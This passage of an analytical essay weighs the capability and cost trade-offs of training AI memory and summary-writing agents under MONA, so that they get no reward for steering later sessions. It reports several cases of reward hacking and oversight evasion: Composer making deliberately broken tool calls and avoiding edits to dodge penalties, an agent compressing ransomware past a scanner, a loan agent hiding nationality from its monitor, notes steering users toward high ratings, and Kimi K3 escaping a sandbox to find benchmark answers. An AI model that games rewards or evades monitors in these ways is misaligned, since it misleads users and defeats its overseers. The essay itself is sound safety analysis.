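|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 51.4% | 45.7% | 42.9% |
| BFCL | 62.4% | 60.0% | 58.0% |
| DSBench | 47.7% | 44.0% | 42.8% |

Removing all credit along the chain lowered success by 2.4 to 5.7 percentage points. The largest drop was on LiveCodeBench, where the scores are consistent with a test set of 35 problems, so 5.7 points would be only two problems.

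The last column is also puzzling because setting γ to zero did less harm than setting λ to zero on all three benchmarks, even though it removes everything that setting λ to zero removes and the value of the new note as well. One possible reason is that a new note starts with the average value of the notes that led to it, and adding that estimate without passing actual results back along the chain may contribute little information.

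A higher γ, which extends credit further, didn't always improve results. On LiveCodeBench's training tasks, success peaked at about 63% with γ near 0.5 and fell to about 56% at 0.9, while on BFCL, values between 0.8 and 1 worked best. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, where past experience helps less, MemQ beat the best alternative on new questions by less than 1 point.

Across five benchmarks of interactive tasks, coding and tool use, MemQ solved 56.2% of new tasks. MemRL, a similar system that credits only the notes used in the current task, solved 53.2%, and the same models without memory solved 48.5%. MemRL therefore got most of the benefit of memory without passing credit along chains.

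However, these comparisons don't measure how much capability is lost by withholding the later payoff. Both MemRL and MemQ with γ at zero still set a note's value using the result of a later task that used it. They leave out only the indirect results, which come through other notes. To withhold the later payoff completely, a developer would have to set each note's value without using any task in which the note was read.

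The pressure towards notes that steer later sessions also remains when the model is left untrained. If the travel assistant's note about fare conditions keeps leading to five-star ratings, MemQ raises the value of that note and of the notes that led to it, so the assistant retrieves them more often.

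## Whether a company could afford the cost

OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor have described their memory features in public without mentioning any reward based on results in later sessions. If they don't use such a reward, they lose almost nothing today by continuing without it. That would change once rival products were trained with one. Even then, a company could accept a task success rate a few points lower if leaving out the reward prevented rare but expensive failures that the company itself would have to pay for.

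### How current products write memory

In 2024, ChatGPT saved notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". *Dreaming* describes the background process that OpenAI added in 2025 and rebuilt in 2026. The process compiles memories from many past conversations and updates them over time, so a planned trip is later recorded as a past one. OpenAI tests whether the model recalls facts, follows preferences and gives answers that are still current. In one of these tests, the model gets credit for using a remembered fact correctly, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it trains on such tests or whether it uses any reward to train the process that writes the memories.

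Anthropic sells a service on which other companies run agents that store their memories as files. Anthropic reports in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* that it optimized this memory against internal benchmarks for agents that improve across sessions. That could mean reinforcement learning, better instructions or a better file layout.

Anthropic added its own dreaming feature in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). The feature's documentation, Anthropic's *Dreams*, says that a model reads the memory store and up to 100 past sessions, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and writes a new store. The customer can inspect the new store and discard it. The documentation does not mention training by reward.

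The evidence from coding agents is more detailed but covers a shorter span. When a long task fills the model's context, the agent writes a summary and continues from it, which developers call compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work this way. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to agents that compact their context.

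*Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, explains how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. The final reward for a task applies to everything the model wrote during the task, including each summary. Training therefore rewards a summary that keeps the crucial facts when the task succeeds, and penalizes one that loses them when the task fails.

| Product | What the memory carries over | What the developer says about training the writer | Reach of the reward |
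|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory | Facts and preferences, across conversations | Nothing about reward | Not public |
| Claude Managed Agents memory | Files, across sessions | "Optimized against internal benchmarks" | Not public |
| Claude dreaming | A rewritten store, across sessions | Nothing about reward | Not public |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | A compacted context, within one task | Trained to work across context windows | Not stated |
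| Composer | A summary, within one task | Reinforcement learning | The end of the same task |

Cassano and Rush compared Composer's trained summaries with ones it wrote from a carefully tuned prompt of several thousand tokens. The trained summaries halved the error that compaction caused and used about 1,000 tokens instead of more than 5,000. In one task, Composer worked for 170 turns to make the video game Doom run on an unusual simulated processor. It condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000 that included a list of remaining problems for "the next assistant".

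That summary is a note to a later copy of the model, and its reward depends on what the copy does. Under MONA, a developer who counted each context window as a separate step would have to give up that reward, while one who stopped reward at the end of the task could keep it. Withholding reward for later payoff therefore sacrifices little capability at the boundary between sessions, but possibly a lot inside a long task. However, Cassano and Rush compared trained summaries only with prompted ones, so training on approval might have produced some of the same improvement.

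Dreaming could also reduce the capability lost by withholding reward for a memory's later payoff. A model that rereads a hundred sessions can fix the notes that turned out to be wrong or useless, without sending any reward to the agent that wrote them. But the model could also keep a note because the note steered users towards high ratings, so a customer would still have to check the revised notes.

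### When MONA's developers would use it

Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, which were too weak and did too little important work to justify the loss in capability. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and to correct the reward when they noticed an agent exploiting it. They expected this approach to stop working for much more capable agents, especially ones that could copy themselves, because some exploits would then go unnoticed or be hard to fix.

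Farquhar and colleagues make an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Suppose a company trains an agent to make money using a computer, and the agent discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A simple scanner of outgoing code would probably catch this. But if the company penalizes the agent in ordinary reinforcement learning whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing by compressing the code, because that wouldn't make the action look more useful to the overseer. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

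This exception could already apply to memory products. A company might scan an agent's notes for attempts to manipulate users and penalize the agent for each one found. If the agent were also rewarded for later sessions, it would have a reason to find wordings that passed the scan but still influenced the user, as the loan agent hid nationality from its monitor. The company could avoid this by using the scanner only to block or report notes, or by keeping the penalty and not rewarding the agent for later sessions.

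The general advice also depends on how often agents cheat, and models have become more capable since 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The incident didn't involve memory, but it took several steps, and an evaluator who looked only at the answers could have missed it.

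### Why companies haven't adopted it

When MONA's developers presented the method on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter asked why companies weren't already using it if it worked for capabilities. To the commenter, it seemed like a very scalable way to train agents that operate computers.

Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, works at Google DeepMind and declined to speculate in public about companies' reasons. But Shah rejected the assumption behind the question, arguing that an informed employee at any leading lab could suggest ways for it to reach its goals faster, even if those goals were only about capabilities. Shah also expected MONA to lower observed reward in many cases, and thought there was so little serious reward hacking at the time that developers probably wouldn't want to use MONA.

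The lack of adoption is therefore weak evidence that MONA substantially reduces capability. A company that tried it would see a lower training reward and might stop there, without running separate tests like those that revealed MONA's advantage in the coding experiment. The original team has also moved on to other work, so MONA has lacked its most likely advocates.

### The price of approval

Approval can be very cheap or very expensive. Farquhar and colleagues list several possible sources, including hand-written rules, a model trained on human preferences, and an AI overseer that follows written principles. At the expensive end, they suggest prediction markets or whole research projects. These can be slow and still be usable, because the judgements are needed only during training.

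The commenter on LessWrong sketched an expensive version for a computer-using agent. The agent would write 10 trillion tokens in training, divided into a trillion small actions, and three copies of a model would use 10,000 tokens to debate each action. The debates would use 1,000 times as many tokens as the agent. Shah replied that an agent of that ability would need only one human or model overseer, not debates. Shah also suggested combining about 100 small actions into one step, which would reduce the ratio from 1,000 to 10 even with the debates.

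A memory agent whose step is a whole session needs fewer judgements still. To estimate the price, suppose the overseer reads 20,000 tokens of conversation and notes for each session. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives Composer 2.5's prices as $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written. At those prices:

| Overseer | Work per session | Cost per session | Cost of a million sessions |
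|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Writes 1,000 tokens | $0.0125 | $12,500 |
| Three models in a debate | Write 10,000 tokens in total | $0.055 | $55,000 |
| A person paid $60 an hour | Spends 10 minutes | $10 | $10 million |

Having people approve every session would cost 800 times as much as having a model do it. Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels, which shows that a large company will sometimes pay for human judgement on this scale, but checking a line of algebra takes much less time than reading a session. Most developers would have a model grade the sessions and have people check a sample. Approval would then add a modest cost, and the larger risk is that the model's forecasts are poor.

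### The price of waiting for outcomes

Outcomes cost little to collect when someone has already written questions with known answers, and Memory-R1 needed only 152 such questions for training. Collecting outcomes from real users costs more.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains on such outcomes. The company releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before releasing the next version. Each cycle takes about five hours. For its earlier autocomplete model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and gather the data for the next training step.

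Composer can learn this quickly because users usually react to an edit within an hour. If a travel note proves useful after 30 days and the developer releases a new version every five hours, the model will have changed 144 times before the reward arrives. Jackson and colleagues try to train each version on its own recent behaviour, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They also need large batches because the reward is noisy even when it arrives quickly. A developer who wanted to train memory on real outcomes would have to release new versions much less often or train on old data.

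Simulating the later sessions avoids the wait. If a developer tests each note in five simulated sessions, and the agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000 in each, the test costs about 11 cents per note at Composer's prices, excluding the simulated user. That is nine times as much as having one model approve the note. Simulation is also less accurate for memory than for code, because the value of many notes depends on what a person asks next, and Jackson and colleagues find that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

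Training on real outcomes also requires data that some customers won't share. To reward a note for its effect on a later session, the developer has to keep both sessions and link them to the same user. Anthropic doesn't offer dreaming for data covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or to customers whose contracts forbid it to retain data, unless they host the agents themselves. Training on linked sessions would probably face at least the same limits. An overseer who forecasts a note's value still has to read the first session, but needs no data from later ones.

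The last cost is fixing exploits. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing a task by making a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

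Withholding later rewards might not have prevented either exploit, because each worked within a single response. An overseer who judged the action itself would probably have disapproved of a broken tool call, but might have approved of a sensible-looking question. Both exploits also left traces that Cursor could find in its data, and a multi-step exploit might not leave such traces.

### A break-even example

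Whether withholding pays depends on how much success it loses, what a success is worth and how many costly failures it prevents. Consider a company with an assistant like the one in the travel example, under these assumptions:

- The company trains on 1 million sessions and then serves 100 million before it replaces the model.
- A successful session is worth $0.20, which is what a subscriber pays per session at $20 a month and 100 sessions.
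- With approval, a model grades every training session and people recheck 2% of them, for $212,500 in total. Training on outcomes would instead need five simulated sessions per note, for $112,500. Approval therefore costs $100,000 more.
- A failure that withholding prevents, such as the assistant skipping the refund rules because of an earlier note, would have cost the company $50 in refunds, support and lost business.

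Withholding breaks even when:

failures avoided per session = (loss in success rate × value of a success + extra training cost per session served) / cost of a failure

If withholding lowers success by 2 percentage points, this is (0.02 × $0.20 + $0.001) / $50, or one failure in 10,000 sessions. Other losses give these results:

| Effect of withholding on success | Revenue lost | Total cost | Failures it has to prevent |
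|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point higher | −$200,000 | −$100,000 | None |
| No change | $0 | $100,000 | 1 in 50,000 sessions |
| 2 points lower | $400,000 | $500,000 | 1 in 10,000 sessions |
| 10 points lower | $2 million | $2.1 million | 1 in about 2,400 sessions |

A loss of 2 points is close to what Xiao and colleagues measured when they removed credit for later attempts. A loss of 10 is close to the gap Mao and colleagues found between separate grades and the best use of final answers. A gain, as in the first row, would require ordinary training to exploit loopholes, as it did in the MONA experiments.

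At this scale, each point of lost success costs the large company $200,000, far more than the $12,500 it would pay for a model to grade all the training sessions. Having people grade every session would cost $10 million, half the company's maximum revenue of $20 million. A small company that served only a million sessions would lose $4,000 from a 2-point drop, but it would still have to pay the extra $100,000 unless it trained on less data.

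The result depends most on who pays for the failures. Suppose that users trace only one failure in ten to the assistant. Each failure then costs the company $5 on average, and withholding has to prevent one failure in every 1,000 sessions to break even. The harm to users is the same in both cases. None of the experiments with memory agents measured how often cross-episode credit causes such failures, so the example gives a break-even rate but doesn't show whether a real product would reach it.

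### Losses that companies have accepted for safety

Moonshot accepted a measurable loss in capability when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because anyone can download the model and no one can recall it. Constantin reports that a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The removal dropped K3.1 Pro to second place, behind a rival open model from DeepSeek that scored 85.7%.

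The released model was still competitive at ordinary coding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points on a skill it wanted the model to have less of, so most of that loss isn't a capability cost in the sense used here. It is like the reward the loan agent loses by ignoring nationality. Worse memory, by contrast, would affect nearly every customer, on tasks the company wants the model to do well.

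A loss of 2 points in general performance would also be significant compared with the gain from a new release. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from its predecessor's 55.95%. Losing 2 points would undo almost two fifths of that improvement.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling this delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. No safety incident had forced the delay. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural break between models and would use the computers for other training.

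The delay may set back capabilities less than its length suggests. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this wait to have a larger effect if the company keeps doing it, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

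Training memory without rewarding its later payoff is more like the repeated wait, because the company would take the loss again with every model. Moonshot and Anthropic have both accepted visible losses for safety, but neither has accepted a permanent reduction in the general quality of its main product.

### Competition, buyers and regulators

Companies compete over differences of a few percent. Cursor built a system for learning from its users, and in one comparison the system increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. A company that invests in gains of this size is unlikely to accept a loss of similar size without a good reason.

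Lost customers could also cost more than lost sessions. If the weaker assistant's success rate in the example falls by 2 points and 5% of its customers leave as a result, revenue falls by a further $1 million. To break even, withholding the reward would then have to prevent one $50 failure in about 3,300 sessions instead of one in 10,000.

However, business customers pay for reliability and control. Anthropic advertises that its agents' memory logs every change and allows earlier versions to be restored. One customer, the Japanese company Rakuten, reports that memory cut its agents' first-attempt errors by 97% and costs by 27%. It also values being able to see what the agents have learned. Another customer, Wisedocs, verifies documents 30% faster with memory.

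These examples only partly support withholding. Buyers who measure errors would also notice if withholding made memory worse. They would pay for the safety benefit only if they could see the failures it prevents. When they can't see those failures, as with the omitted refund rules, competition favours the assistant with the higher rating.

Regulators and outside auditors could look for problems that customers miss. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access. Lifland supports all three. Such an evaluator could find out how far into later sessions the reward in memory training extends, and test whether notes steer those sessions. If a law set the same limit on that reward for every company in a country, none would lose customers to a domestic rival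 by complying, but companies in countries without the law could still gain an advantage.

Amodei also thinks companies can raise one another's standards without a law. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. But this works only for practices that people outside the company know about, and companies currently publish almost nothing about how they reward memory. A company that trained memory without rewarding its later payoff would have to announce this and let someone check it before it could attract recruits or customers.
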